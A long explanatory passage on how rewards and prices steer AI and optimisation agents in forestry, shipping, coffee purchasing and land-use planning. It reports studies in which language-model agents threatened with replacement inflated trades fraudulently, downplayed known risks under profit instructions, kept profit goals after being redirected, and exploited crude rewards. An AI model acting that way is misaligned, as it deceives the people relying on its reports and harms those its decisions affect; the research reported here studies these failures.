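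At 3% interest the change is even more sudden. With a deadwood price of €390, the agent fells part of the stand every 30 years and keeps roughly 10 cubic metres of deadwood per hectare. At €391 it switches to producing deadwood, and at €400 it clear-cuts only once in 300 years and keeps 138 cubic metres. Gnista found no deadwood price that produced a forest in between, although a carbon price of €40 produced one with 22 cubic metres. An owner who wants 20 cubic metres would do better to set that amount as a constraint than to keep adjusting the price.

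Discounting accounts for much of the apparent cost. At 3% interest, a deadwood price of €360 cut the present value of the timber by 37%, from €1,579 to €996 per hectare. But it eventually raised average yearly timber income from €226 to €260, because the owner felled larger trees. Waiting for that income leaves the current owner worse off but benefits a later generation.

These results come from one simulated stand with known prices and a growth model the agent can rely on. They show how a plan changes with the reward, but they are much weaker evidence of how many beetles or fungi would return.

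### Why carbon is a poor stand-in for wildlife

In Gnista's results, plans that stored more carbon also left more deadwood. This gives some support to letting carbon represent the whole forest, which may appeal to designers because carbon is easier to measure than wildlife and markets already trade it. But a carbon price was an expensive way to get deadwood. At 1% interest, the plan with a carbon price of €100 gave up 43% of the timber value and left 37.6 cubic metres of deadwood, while the plan with a deadwood price of €400 gave up 18% and left 42.2. The carbon plan also stored more carbon, so the comparison is fair only if deadwood is the goal.

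Some plants do worse where forests store more carbon. Carter and Buma (2024), in *Understory plant biodiversity is inversely related to carbon storage in a high-carbon ecosystem*, compared 27 plots in Alaska's Tongass National Forest. Plots had about two fewer understory plant species for every extra 50 tonnes of tree carbon per hectare. Big trees probably take the light and nutrients that small plants need. A measure that gives more weight to common plants showed no decline, which suggests that the missing species were rare. The sample is small and shows only a correlation, and over larger regions carbon and vertebrate diversity tend to rise together. A carbon map might therefore help an agent choose which region to protect but mislead it when it chooses between two stands.

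Climate policy can also increase felling. Finland's bioeconomy policy calls for more wood to replace fossil fuels. *Managing Forests for Biodiversity Conservation and Climate Change Mitigation* (Azuero-Pedraza, Lauri and colleagues, 2024) added a limit on regional species loss to a model of the forest economy. More biodiversity was lost in the scenario with stronger climate action than in the reference scenario.

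An agent rewarded for two goals may learn to meet only the easier one. In *BoreaRL*, Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues (2025) trained agents on simulated northern forests that grow on permafrost. Each year an agent could add or remove up to 100 trees per hectare and change the share of conifers. One reward counted carbon, and another penalised heat that reached the frozen ground. Dense conifer forest takes up a lot of carbon, but its dark canopy absorbs summer heat that can thaw the soil. Agents rewarded for carbon learned quickly and built up stands of about 1,280 trees per hectare. Agents rewarded only for protecting permafrost barely improved with training. A designer who combines these rewards should check each score separately, because a rising total may come entirely from carbon.

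### What satellites and lasers miss

An agent can protect old forest only if its data show where that forest is. Laser scans from aircraft estimate the height and volume of trees about as well as ordinary field surveys do. They are worse at estimating age, and their estimates tend towards the average, so an exceptional stand can look ordinary. One company's representative told Ulvdal and colleagues that the company was felling the last of its older forests using a database with proportionally more errors in the remaining semi-natural stands, which makes the data least reliable where a mistake would do the most harm. In a later planning model, the same researchers found that poor data damaged the plan more than giving departments conflicting objectives did.

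Sensors are getting better at finding dead trees. The forestry company Stora Enso already identifies dead spruces in aerial photographs. But an image of a dead trunk doesn't show which fungi and insects live in it, and different species need different kinds of wood. Gnista's model counts only trees that were at least 10 cm thick when they died, although thinner deadwood also supports many species. An agent rewarded per cubic metre of deadwood could meet its target with wood that is of little use to the rarest species.

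Planning studies often measure a forest's structure instead of its wildlife. Sedmák, Brodrechtova and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying biodiversity and ecosystem service trade-offs*, simulated a Slovak landscape for 120 years and found a clear conflict between wood production and biodiversity. They measured biodiversity with an index of how much the trees varied in species, spacing, height and crown. A growth model can calculate this index for any future year, but it can't calculate how many woodpeckers there will be. Varied forests probably suit more species, but an agent that maximised the index could still produce a varied stand with no woodpeckers.

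Field surveys can check directly for the species, but no company can afford to survey every stand each year. An agent could list the stands where a small change in habitat value would reverse its decision, and field staff could visit those before felling begins.

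## Freight routes and purchasing

Unlike forest planning software, which works from data about the forest, software that routes parcels or buys coffee usually has data on hours, fuel and prices but not on the land and sea it affects. Saving time, fuel or money sometimes also reduces ecological harm, and designers need to know when it does.

### What a delivery route minimises

The parcel company UPS uses a program called ORION to plan routes for its 55,000 American delivery drivers, each of whom makes about 140 to 160 stops a day. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, give its objective. ORION looks for the order of stops with the lowest total of

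travel cost + waiting cost + lateness penalties + penalties for departing from the usual order

Travel cost covers the driver's time and the miles driven. A waiting cost applies when a driver reaches a customer too early. Late arrivals are allowed but penalized, as are breaches of the old-forest rule in the Swedish plan.

The first version of UPS's routing software had no penalties for changing the usual order of stops, and field tests showed that drivers couldn't use its routes. The routes changed from day to day and didn't fit how staff had loaded the van. UPS added the missing penalties, along with one for travelling between stops where the driver would have to turn left or zigzag across a busy street, because both make accidents more likely. A designer could penalise the use of a road through a toad crossing in the same way. But drivers may never notice the toads, so their complaints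 may not reveal that this penalty is missing, as they would if parcels were hard to find.

UPS estimates that each year ORION saves 100 million miles (about 7 miles per driver per working day), 10 million gallons of fuel and 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. These are the company's own figures, though a finance group with no stake in the project checked the cost savings.

ORION reduces emissions without an environmental term because the cost it minimizes already includes miles. A carbon price would probably change the routes very little. At $100 a tonne, the avoided carbon dioxide is worth $10 million a year, while UPS estimates that ORION saves it $300 million to $400 million a year.

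The cheapest route can do more harm than a more expensive one if it runs through habitat, or if it burns extra fuel to save the driver's time. Cheaper delivery can also lead to more deliveries. As with irrigation, using less fuel per parcel doesn't guarantee using less fuel overall. ORION also lets UPS sell customers a chosen delivery window for a small fee, and meeting those windows can add miles.

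### Where ships meet whales

A whale strike costs a shipping company much less than a late arrival, and often nothing. Nisi, Welch and colleagues mapped collision risk in *Ship collision risk threatens whales across the world's oceans* (2024), using 435,000 records of whale locations and the tracks of 176,000 large ships. For each square of ocean, they multiplied an index of whale use by an index of ship traffic that gives faster ships more weight.

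Large ships travel through 92% of the ranges of blue, fin, humpback and sperm whales. Fewer than 7% of collision hotspots, defined as the riskiest 1% of ocean grid squares for each species, have any measure to prevent strikes, and almost none have a mandatory one. Slow zones over another 2.6% of the ocean's surface would cover all of these hotspots. More than 95% of the hotspots lie in waters where a single country controls marine resources, so national governments could propose most of the speed limits. However, the risk scores measure how much ships and whales overlap, so they don't show how many whales are killed.

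Nobody has a good count of how often ships strike whales. The crew of a large ship is unlikely to notice a collision, according to the US agency NOAA Fisheries. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Large Whales and Vessel Strikes* estimates that about 64% of North Atlantic right whale deaths, from all causes, are never observed. An agent that learned from voyage records would therefore find almost no strikes in them. Its designer has to supply the collision risk separately, from a map of where whales live.

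A ship's speed affects whether hitting a whale kills it. A curve fitted to past collisions puts the chance of death at about 21% at 8.6 knots, 50% at 11.8 knots and 79% at 15 knots. The curve is very uncertain at low speeds, with a plausible range of 3% to 60% at 8 knots. In a May letter, the Marine Mammal Commission (2026) called slowing to 10 knots one of the most effective ways to reduce both strikes and deaths, but noted that large ships can kill at any speed above 5 knots. The model in Garrison, Lisi and colleagues' *The effects of vessel speed and size on the lethality of strikes* (2025) is consistent with earlier findings that heavy ships are especially lethal. Slowing a large container ship may therefore save fewer whales than the curve suggests.

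Copying human captains would not solve the problem. Pant, Fernandez and Sahoo (2026), in *Inverse Control Constrained Optimization of Vessel Speed Decisions Under Environmental Risk*, tried to infer the priorities behind ship speeds in the US Arctic from 14 million position records. They assumed that each speed was a compromise between the ship's usual speed and the risks from ice and to whales, and estimated the weight given to each. Increasing the weight on whales in the fitted model barely changed the best speed, while increasing the weight on ice lowered it more consistently. Tugs and towing vessels supplied 70% of the records, so this is weak evidence about container ships. But an agent that learned its reward function from these voyages would probably give whales a low priority.

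### A speed limit in a route planner

A route planner can divide a voyage into legs and calculate the time and fuel each leg takes at each speed. A speed limit removes the faster options on legs inside the protected zone, and a closed area removes those legs. A weighted penalty for expected harm keeps every option but makes the harmful ones score worse. *A multi-objective optimization framework for reducing the impact of ship noise* (2024) describes another method, which treats fuel and the noise that reaches marine mammals as separate objectives and sets the ship's speed leg by leg. Someone then has to choose among the resulting trade-offs.

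Suppose a ship has to sail 600 nautical miles, 100 of them across a whale feeding ground. It burns 0.1 tonnes of fuel per mile at 16 knots, and fuel use per mile rises with the square of speed. Fuel costs $625 a tonne and each hour at sea costs $2,000, which makes 16 knots the cheapest speed. Suppose also that ships hit one whale in every 1,000 crossings of the feeding ground and none elsewhere. With the curve above, these invented numbers give:

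| Plan | Hours | Fuel (tonnes) | Cost ($) | Whale deaths per 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct at 16 knots | 37.5 | 60.0 | 112,500 | 8.5 |
| Direct, at 10 knots in the feeding ground | 41.25 | 53.9 | 116,191 | 3.2 |
| Detour of 60 extra miles at 16 knots | 41.25 | 66.0 | 123,750 | 0 |

An agent that minimises cost picks the direct route at full speed. If ships are limited to 10 knots in the feeding ground, it switches to the slow plan, and if the area is closed, it switches to the detour. If whale deaths are priced instead, the slow plan becomes the cheapest of the three at about $7 million per whale, and the detour becomes the cheapest at about $23.5 million. An agent free to choose any speed would begin to slow down at lower prices.

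These thresholds depend on a strike rate that nobody knows well. If ships hit ten times as many whales as assumed, the slow plan becomes the cheapest once each whale is valued at about $0.7 million. The estimated number of deaths under the slow plan may also be too high, because slower ships hit fewer whales, or too low, because strikes by large ships are so often fatal.

An agent choosing between these plans needs to count harm to whales separately from carbon. The detour is the safest plan for whales but burns the most fuel, so an agent that counted carbon but not whales would rank it last. The slow plan emits less carbon than full speed and is safer for whales. Slower ships also make less underwater noise.

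Speed limits and closed areas can shift harm elsewhere. If the ship in the example must still arrive in 37.5 hours, the agent will make up time by sailing at about 18 knots outside the feeding ground. The voyage then burns 68.5 tonnes of fuel, more than the detour would, and any whales missing from the map face a faster ship. A closed area can push ships to its edge, because the shortest way around follows it. Nisi and colleagues warn that traffic can spill into other sensitive waters. A planner with a speed limit therefore needs a later arrival time and a whale map that covers the whole route.

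### What a coffee buyer can see

A ship at least passes through the habitat it affects. A purchasing agent may be thousands of miles from the farm, and what it receives is usually a price, a quantity and a delivery date. *CoffeeBench* (2026), by Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, shows how a test of such agents can leave out the land. Separate language-model agents run two farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days. They negotiate, trade and pay invoices, and each tries to maximise

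net income = revenue − cost of goods sold − operating expenses − interest paid + interest received

The researchers tested eight models by having each run one of the roasters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, an average of $15,925, and GPT-6 Astra came second with $14,369. Sonnet offered farmers an average of 15% less than their asking price for unroasted coffee, while the other models offered 2% to 9% less. It paid about $4 per kilogram, and the others paid $5 to $7. The researchers conclude that its lead came largely at the farms' expense. The farmers had little bargaining power because they had only two roasters to sell to, so a buyer in a bigger market might gain less.

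The simulated farms have production costs, daily limits and delivery problems, but no land, water or forest. A top score is therefore evidence of commercial skill, but not of ecological care. The effect of Sonnet's hard bargaining on a real forest would be unclear, because lower prices leave farmers less money to look after their land but also make it less profitable to clear more land.

The two farms differ in ways the agents aren't told. One ships reliably, while the other produces more cheaply but often delivers late or short. A roaster can discover this from experience, because missing beans leave a gap in its stock. Suppose one farm had also cut down a forest to plant its coffee. Its beans would arrive on the same day and roast just as well, so the roaster would learn nothing about the clearance from 90 days of trade. If the newly cleared land produced cheaper coffee, the roaster would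 learn to prefer that farm.

Explicit prohibitions can work when the agent itself commits the misconduct. In a separate test, the researchers threatened to replace roasters that missed a revenue target. Two copies of GPT-6 Astra then sold each other coffee at about 60 times the market price so both could book the revenue. Adding one sentence that either prohibited fraud or warned of an audit stopped the inflated trades. A sentence prohibiting deforestation would be harder to follow, because a buyer has to find out what the supplier did.

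### When the objective is profit

An agent told to maximise profit may read evidence of harm more leniently. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested this in 3,600 trials with eight models. Each model reviewed one of three documents for a fictional maker of cleaning products. The documents concerned a rise in workplace injuries, a cluster of near-accidents on one shift, and a product on the boundary between two safety categories. In each, a company expert offered a reassuring explanation of an ambiguous warning sign.

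Some trials added a paragraph instructing the model to treat profit as the primary objective and not to miss material risks. With this paragraph, the share of judgments that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points, and recommendations to alert the company's board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of their reasoning traces, so they had not simply overlooked it.

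In a follow-up with four models, instructions to maximise efficiency or growth had much the same effect as instructions to maximise profit. Asking for both profit and safety did not clearly remove this effect, since dismissals were still 6.4 points above the baseline, a difference close to the conventional threshold for significance. Asking for safety alone changed dismissals by only 0.6 points.

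Of the eight models, two shifted by more than 15 points and three, including Claude Haiku 4.5, hardly changed. When the danger was obvious, every model reported it, whatever its objective. All eight are older than the models in CoffeeBench.

The documents in So's study concerned workplace and product safety, so applying the result to ecosystems is an inference. That inference seems reasonable for purchasing, where the evidence is often a blurry satellite image and a supplier's assurance that the clearing is old. It also fits the tractor game, in which a change to the scoring instructions greatly altered how models treated animals. But the increase in dismissed warnings may not be exactly 6.8 points when a buying agent handles warnings about forests.

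Adding an environmental goal later may not work either. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), agents traded shares in a simulation where profit conflicted directly with low emissions. Nearly all the models told to maximise profit kept doing so despite news and messages that pushed the other way. Some runs replaced the profit goal with an emissions goal partway through. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. A company that gives a new forest goal to a purchasing agent already in use should check that the agent's purchases change.

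### A yes-or-no rule for cleared land

The European Union's deforestation regulation bars companies from selling certain goods in the EU if they come from land where forest was cleared after 31 December 2020, even if those goods are cheaper. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, along with many products made from them. The goods must also have been produced in line with the laws of the country of origin. The buyer needs the coordinates of every plot where the goods were produced, and a full outline of most plots larger than four hectares.

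A purchasing agent first rejects any coffee lot with a failed or missing plot, then looks for the best price among the rest, so a supplier can't win the order by discounting coffee from cleared land.

The regulation is law, but as of early December 2026 its main obligations don't yet apply. They start on 30 December (HotNews.ro, *30 decembrie 2026*, 2026) for large and medium-sized companies, and on 30 June 2027 for most micro and small ones. The start had been postponed repeatedly, but Condon's *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* (2026) reported in September that it would go ahead. Enforcement is still untested, and Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) warned in October that large palm oil companies risked violations.

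A fixed cutoff date for forest clearing is easy to check but arbitrary. A farm that cleared its forest in November 2020 passes, while one that cleared it in January 2021 fails. An agent that only has to buy from farms that pass has no incentive to choose one that is restoring its forest. The rule also covers only forest, so soy grown on ploughed savanna can pass.

Some plots will be hard to judge. Coffee grown under shade trees can look like forest from above, so a satellite map may show clearance where a farmer only cut back the trees. So's results support giving these cases to a reviewer, human or AI, with no profit target. If the evidence is still unclear, the agent should treat the plot as failing until someone checks it.

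### Other buyers

Even perfect compliance may save little forest. Suppose a region grows 1,000 tonnes of coffee, 300 of them on land cleared after the cut-off date, and EU companies buy 400 tonnes. They can buy all of it from the 700 compliant tonnes, while buyers elsewhere take the rest. Each EU agent reports that all its coffee is deforestation-free, but the farms that cleared forest still sell their whole crop. This is called leakage, which means that the trade a rule is meant to stop moves to buyers or places the rule doesn't cover.

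If EU companies wanted 800 tonnes, they would be 100 tonnes short of compliant coffee. They would then have a reason to pay more for it, and the higher price would give farmers a reason to leave forest standing. A sourcing limit therefore works better when it covers more of the market, and an agent's own compliance rate is a poor measure of how much forest it has saved.

The Amazon soy moratorium covered a much larger share of its market because the major traders joined. In 2006, they agreed not to buy soy grown on newly cleared Amazon land, and the cut-off date later became July 2008. Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, reports that a July study in *Science* found the moratorium reduced deforestation in at-risk areas by 35% in its first decade without hurting productivity.

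The moratorium was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets farmers in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their land. Soy producers objected, and major soy-growing states passed laws withdrawing tax benefits from companies that took part. Chandrasekhar's *Sustainable soy* (2026) describes how the traders also faced an investigation under anti-cartel law. The largest buyers announced their exit on 25 December 2025, according to Mongabay's *Soy giants drop Amazon no-deforestation pledge as subsidies come under threat* (2026), and major traders withdrew in January.

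In August 2026, Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the state laws but also ruled the voluntary pact constitutional. Traders may therefore rejoin, but they would risk losing the tax benefits. At the end of November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the pact as abandoned. The *Science* study estimates that the pact's end could lead to up to 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over the next decade.

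A purchasing agent programmed to follow the moratorium would have obeyed it only until its owner removed the rule. Companies can't drop the EU regulation in the same way, but it applies only to soy sold in the EU, and China is the biggest buyer of Brazil's soy exports.

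## Lake Malawi: land use chosen by the price of ecosystem services

Unlike a pass-or-fail rule for farms, a price can give an agent a reason to improve land that already passes. Economists put prices on ecosystem services, the benefits people get from ecosystems, such as clean water, pollination or flood protection. If every hectare of forest, marsh or farmland has a yearly price for its services, an agent can add up the prices and look for the arrangement of land uses with the highest total.

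Yao (2026), in *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, trained an agent to choose land uses based on the price of ecosystem services for part of the lake's western shore. Lake Malawi, in south-eastern Africa, has more than 1,000 species of cichlid fish found nowhere else, and over five million people depend on it for fish, farming and fresh water. The study is entirely a simulation, in which the agent changed only the labels on a satellite map.

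### The map, the prices and the moves

The map covers 25 km by 25 km and consists of 50 × 50 cells. Each cell is 500 metres across and holds 25 squares of one hectare. Satellite data for 2024 put each square in one of nine classes:

| Land class | Share of the map | Price ($ per hectare a year) | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded land and wetland | 24% | 1,136 | No |
| Water | 12% | 554 | No |
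| Built area | 20% | 295 | Yes |
| Crops | 4% | 246 | Yes |
| Trees | 20% | 238 | Yes |
| Rangeland | 8% | 184 | Yes |
| Bare ground | 12% | 0 | Yes |
| Snow and ice | – | 0 | No |
| Clouds | – | 0 | No |

In each move, the agent picks a cell and relabels up to five hectares of it from one class to another. A forest can become a housing estate, or the other way round, instantly and at no cost. The agent works on patches of 10 × 10 cells and gets at most 500 moves on each, just enough to relabel all 2,500 hectares once. A run also stops after ten moves in a row that change nothing.

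Another limit has no effect. A run is supposed to stop if the flow of water from soil and plants into the air falls too far below its starting level, but Yao set the tolerated fall at 100%, which the agent can never exceed.

The reward for each move is the change it makes in this score:

score = sum of prices + λ × (tree clustering + 3 × crop clustering + 3 × building clustering − 5 × development beside water)

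The score uses each price as a fraction of the highest one, so a cell full of buildings counts as 0.26 and a cell full of trees as 0.21. To measure clustering, the program multiplies each cell's share of a class by the shares in its four neighbours and adds up the results. The clustering score is ln(1 + n), where n is this sum. The last term has the same form but multiplies the crops and buildings in a cell by the water or wetland in neighbouring cells. When λ is 0, the score depends only on the prices.

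### What the agent did under three rewards

Guided by prices alone, the agent spread buildings across the map, mostly over bare ground and rangeland. Yao had expected this because built area has the highest price of any class the agent may change. He compares the result to unconstrained urban sprawl. In a revised version of the study, the agent spread buildings in the same way even though a rule protected the shore.

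The agent exploited the prices. They are so simple that anyone can work out the map with the highest value, which has buildings on every hectare the agent may change. Going by the shares in the table, that map would raise the yearly value of this land from about $8.2 million to $11.8 million and remove all of its trees.

In the second version, Yao set λ to 1. Trees were now concentrated next to existing forest, and there were fewer crops and buildings beside the water than in the first version. Buildings still spread, but in clusters. This layout was more sensible, but it raised the total value of the services by less.

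The second reward still has a serious weakness, because it gives clusters of buildings three times the weight of connected forest. Yao's reason is that trees already have a moderate price, while crops and buildings have higher prices. A patch of 100 forest cells with no water nearby scores about 27. If the agent replaces half the forest with one solid block of buildings, the score rises to about 44. The forest's clustering bonus falls by only 0.7 points, because the logarithm flattens the bonus for large forests, while the new buildings add a bonus of about 15.

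The logarithm also weakens the protection of the shore as more of it is built up. The agent loses about 3.5 points for the first fully built cell next to a cell of open water, but only about 0.5 for the tenth. This penalty protects a wild shore well but a half-built one poorly, although runoff from the tenth development may do as much harm as runoff from the first.

The third version kept the bonuses and raised the price of crops by 35%, to $332. The increase represented farming methods that support more ecosystem services, such as cover crops and trees among the fields. Crops now had the highest price, and the agent turned bare ground and rangeland into farmland instead of buildings. Yao presents this as a way to test policies, and it does show a planner which land uses a set of prices favors.

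The ranking of land uses also depends heavily on small differences in price. A 20% higher price for crops would have put them ahead of buildings, and a price about 24% higher for trees would have put forest first. In the revised version, a simple rule that always takes the best single step did better than the trained agent, so the choice of prices and bonuses probably matters far more here than the learning method.

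### Why buildings cost more than forest

Yao took the ratios between the prices from *Changes in the global value of ecosystem services* (Costanza, de Groot and colleagues, 2014), which averaged studies from many countries. It values a hectare of urban land at $6,661 a year and a hectare of tropical forest at $5,382. The estimates for tropical forest range from $1,581 to $20,851, so the difference that ranked urban land above forest and produced the sprawl is well within the uncertainty.

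The global figure for urban land may describe parks. *Valuing New Jersey's Ecosystem Services and Natural Capital* (Liu, Costanza and colleagues, 2010) priced urban green space at $2,473 an acre and built-on or barren land at zero. The green-space price is about $6,700 per hectare in 2007 dollars, very close to the global urban figure. If the global figure is also based on green space, the agent was credited with the value of parks when it put up buildings.

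Other studies value built land differently. *The Influence of Land Use Change on Ecosystem Service Value*, a study of a Chinese district, gives it no value. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Ecosystem Service Value Determined by Land-Use Changes* also counts the harm that built land does to water supply and air. *Responses of Ecosystem Services to Urbanization-Induced Land Use Changes* gives built land a value because the built area around Hangzhou contains parks and gardens. Pricing built land at zero would have stopped the sprawl at Lake Malawi, but cropland would then have been worth $8 a hectare more than forest, so an agent that counted only prices would still have had a reason to cut down the forest.

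Yao tried to fit the prices to Malawi by scaling them to an estimate from a master's thesis, which valued the services of Lake Chiuta, a wetland in the south of the country, at $554 a hectare. The scaling multiplied every price by the same number, but dividing by the highest price then cancelled that number out, so the step had no effect on the agent, which still followed global averages.

### How researchers arrive at a price

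If an ecosystem service has a market price, as with fish or reeds from a marsh, researchers can multiply the catch or harvest by what buyers pay. Most services have no market, so researchers estimate the costs that an ecosystem spares people. To price a coastal wetland's protection against storms, they combine records of past damage and storm tracks with maps of the wetland and the buildings behind it. The Global Platform for Sustainable Cities used this kind of approach to compare a wetland park in Guangzhou with a housing development, counting cooler streets and lower healthcare costs among the benefits. A related method prices a service at the cost of replacing it, for example with a water treatment plant.

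Researchers can also use house prices to estimate part of an ecosystem's value. If two similar homes sell for different amounts and only one is near a park, part of the difference is the value of living near it. They can also survey people about how much they would pay to keep or improve an ecosystem. Surveys can measure the value of a place that people never visit but want to exist, though the payments are hypothetical.

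The choice of method can greatly change the estimated value. De Groot (2012) lists values for recreation at sea from two British studies. One used market prices and gave $7 a hectare, while the other used the sea's contribution to income and gave $1,268. A survey in Samoa gave $1.

Original studies are slow and expensive, so most planners use benefit transfer. In the simplest form, they multiply an average value per hectare from studies elsewhere by the number of hectares. A more careful form transfers a formula that adjusts the value for factors such as local incomes and site size. The French Treasury took a similar approach when it analysed 2,944 values from 365 case studies, accounting for the method and continent of each. The database behind many such averages is still patchy. The Ecosystem Services Partnership's *ESVD Global Update* (2020) covers 4,042 values from 693 studies and offers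 its averages only for illustration and finding gaps.

In a rare check on the simple method, Liu and colleagues compared their transferred prices for New Jersey with values estimated from local house sales. For beaches, the transferred price of $42,147 an acre fell within the local range of $31,540 to $43,718. For urban green space, the local estimates were over $10,000 an acre, about four times the transferred price. Benefit transfer can therefore work, but a planner without local data can't tell whether a transferred price is close to the local value.

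Newer studies adjust prices to the location. *A novel unit value method for urban ecosystem services assessment*, published in 2025, corrects values in Wuhan, China, for local natural resources, the economy and changes over time. In 2026, *Segmented optimization for river ecological corridor width based on ecosystem services* used separate prices for rural and urban stretches of a river near Beijing to set the width of its protected strip. An agent given one price for trees would value them the same in both stretches.

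### Costanza's global totals

In the most famous use of benefit transfer, Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues priced 17 services across 16 types of ecosystem (*The value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital*, 1997). They estimated that the world's ecosystems were worth about $33 trillion a year, much more than the world's economic output. The figure made ecosystem services a popular subject among researchers and governments.

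The 2014 update valued the world's ecosystem services in 2011 at $125 trillion a year, when world output was about $75 trillion. The original estimate was $46 trillion in the same 2007 dollars, so the total nearly tripled even though the area of tropical forest, wetland and coral reef shrank. Almost all of the increase came from new studies. The average value of a hectare of coral reef, for instance, rose from about $8,000 to $352,000 a year as researchers added estimates of storm protection, erosion control and recreation.

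These revisions are normal for a young field, but they can mislead an agent. A reef benefits the coast just as much before anyone studies it as afterwards, yet an optimiser would treat the unstudied reef as 40 times less valuable.

Critics objected that the total made no sense, because people would die without any ecosystem services, so their value must be infinite. Costanza and colleagues replied that people would also die without farming, yet statisticians measure its contribution to the economy as a modest share of output. Their total describes what ecosystems contribute now, not the price of losing them all. They call the simple transfer behind it "a crude first approximation at best" and say it is mainly useful for raising awareness. For land-use planning, they recommend comparing how values change under different scenarios.

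### What the next hectare is worth

An agent makes decisions about particular hectares, and their value can be far from the average. The OECD gives the example of a moderately sized recreation site in Britain, which might be worth £1,000 or £65,000 a year depending only on where it is.

As with old forest stands, the value of a hectare also depends on how many are left. Suppose a wetland of 100 hectares protects a town from floods, and that with A hectares left the protection is worth

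1,000,000 × (1 − (1 − A/100)²) dollars a year

| Wetland left (hectares) | Total value ($) | Average per hectare ($) | Loss if one more hectare goes ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 750,000 | 15,000 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 190,000 | 19,000 | 18,100 |

An agent that prices every hectare at the original average of $10,000 overvalues the first hectare a hundredfold and greatly undervalues the last ones. If developers offer $12,000 a year per hectare, it sells the whole wetland for a net gain of $200,000. Selling 60 hectares and keeping 40 would produce the largest net gain, $360,000. If developers offer $8,000, the agent sells nothing, although selling 40 hectares would leave people better off by $160,000.

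A fixed price per hectare therefore tends to produce all-or-nothing plans. Yao's price-only reward has this flaw, and it could also have failed in the opposite direction. Wetland has the highest price, so if the agent had been allowed to change it, the highest-scoring map would have been all wetland, with no farms or homes. Yao lists the lack of diminishing returns among the study's limitations.

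### What pricing has in its favour

Even a poor price has some advantages over leaving the ecosystem out. Costanza and colleagues point out that any decision to give up some marsh for housing implies a value for the marsh. Stating a price lets other people see that value and argue with it. In the case of the sprawl at Lake Malawi, anyone who reads the price list can see that buildings are priced above trees, whereas a planner who simply preferred buildings might never have written that preference down.

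Prices also suit existing software, since designers can add one to any reward measured in money, as in the tests with leaching and deadwood. The strongest practical argument for prices is that they apply to partial losses. An agent given only a limit will often go right up to it, as the wheat agents capped at 200 kg of nitrogen did. A price gives the agent a reason to protect every hectare, including those above the legal minimum. Prices can also help after damage is done. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *From Beaches to Pine Barrens* describes how New Jersey officials could cite a value of $1,299 an acre a year to claim compensation if an oil spill ruined the coastal shelf.

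### Missing services, thresholds and time

That $1,299 depends on which studies are included. Using only peer-reviewed work, Liu and colleagues valued the shelf at $620 an acre. They had peer-reviewed values for 26% of the combinations of land type and service they expected to matter, and counted the rest as zero.

The researchers replied that further studies would raise the totals, so the current ones are conservative. That is a fair defence of a total, but an agent compares different kinds of land, and more values are missing for some kinds than for others. When the researchers added six more studies, the estimated value of estuaries rose from $715 an acre to about $11,650, while that of freshwater wetlands rose only from $8,695 to about $11,570. An agent forced to sacrifice one of them would have chosen the estuary using the first estimates and the wetland using the second. Designers should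 therefore give each missing value a plausible range and check whether the agent's choice changes within it.

Prices also work badly near a point of no return, because they treat each lost hectare as doing a similar amount of harm. A bay can absorb nutrients for years and then lose its fish within a few seasons. Costanza and colleagues accept this and argue for models that simulate the whole system, including its tipping points. One such model put the value of the world's ecosystem services at about 4.5 times world output in 2000. But modelers can only include thresholds that someone knows about, and ecologists often find a threshold by watching an ecosystem cross it. Where a loss would be permanent, it seems safer to combine the price with a limit. Yao does this by putting wetland off limits, but the rule protects only the wetland's area, so a marsh could fill with farm runoff and still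 be counted at full price.

As in forestry, the interest rate strongly affects a price that covers future years. Liu and colleagues valued New Jersey's ecosystem services at $11 billion a year. As a lasting asset, they are worth $1.1 trillion at an interest rate of 1%, $367 billion at 3% and $138 billion at 8%.

Some economists respond by using a discount rate that falls over time, because interest rates in the distant future are unknown. Starting from 3%, this raises the value to $640 billion. Another method, which gives each new generation its own discounting, produces a value of $870 billion. Both methods give more weight to people who are not yet born, but neither establishes how much weight they should have. Yao's reward avoids this question by comparing yearly values, but it wrongly credits the agent with a forest's full value as soon as the agent relabels bare ground as trees, when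 real trees would take decades to provide that value.

### Whose money, and what it can replace

Surveys measure what people are willing to pay, and poor people can't pay much, so a wetland that feeds a poor village may get a lower price than one that improves the view from expensive houses. Costanza and colleagues report that national income per person helps explain why prices for inland wetlands differ. An agent that used these prices to decide where in the world to drain a marsh would tend to pick a poor country.

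Costanza and colleagues point out that some methods, such as avoided cost, don't depend on what people say they would pay. These methods remove only part of the bias, because a marsh that shields mansions from a storm prevents more expensive damage than one that shields huts. Economists can also give more weight to a poorer person's dollar. This seems the better remedy, but someone has to choose the weights, and a designer who leaves them out has in effect chosen to count everyone's dollars equally.

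Adding up prices also lets a gain in one ecosystem offset the loss of another. Yao's satellite classes have one label for trees, so an agent using prices alone could fell an old forest, plant the same area of saplings elsewhere and keep the same score. The forest's birds would have nowhere to live until the saplings matured.

The United Nations system of ecosystem accounts, which the UN Statistical Commission adopted in 2021, offers a partial answer. Countries first record the area and condition of each ecosystem and the services it supplies. They can then add monetary values, but the guidance on these has a weaker status than the standard for the physical accounts. An agent that reported this way would show the loss of old forest in its physical accounts even if its monetary total stayed the same.

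The accounts' monetary values are estimates of what a service would sell for if it had a market, which can be much less than it is worth to the people who use it. A single category can also cover very different land. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, counts woodland and grassland inside towns as urban, so an average per urban hectare would combine woodland with car parks. That average would be harmless in a national summary but could cause the same trouble as at Lake Malawi if a designer used it as the price of a building.

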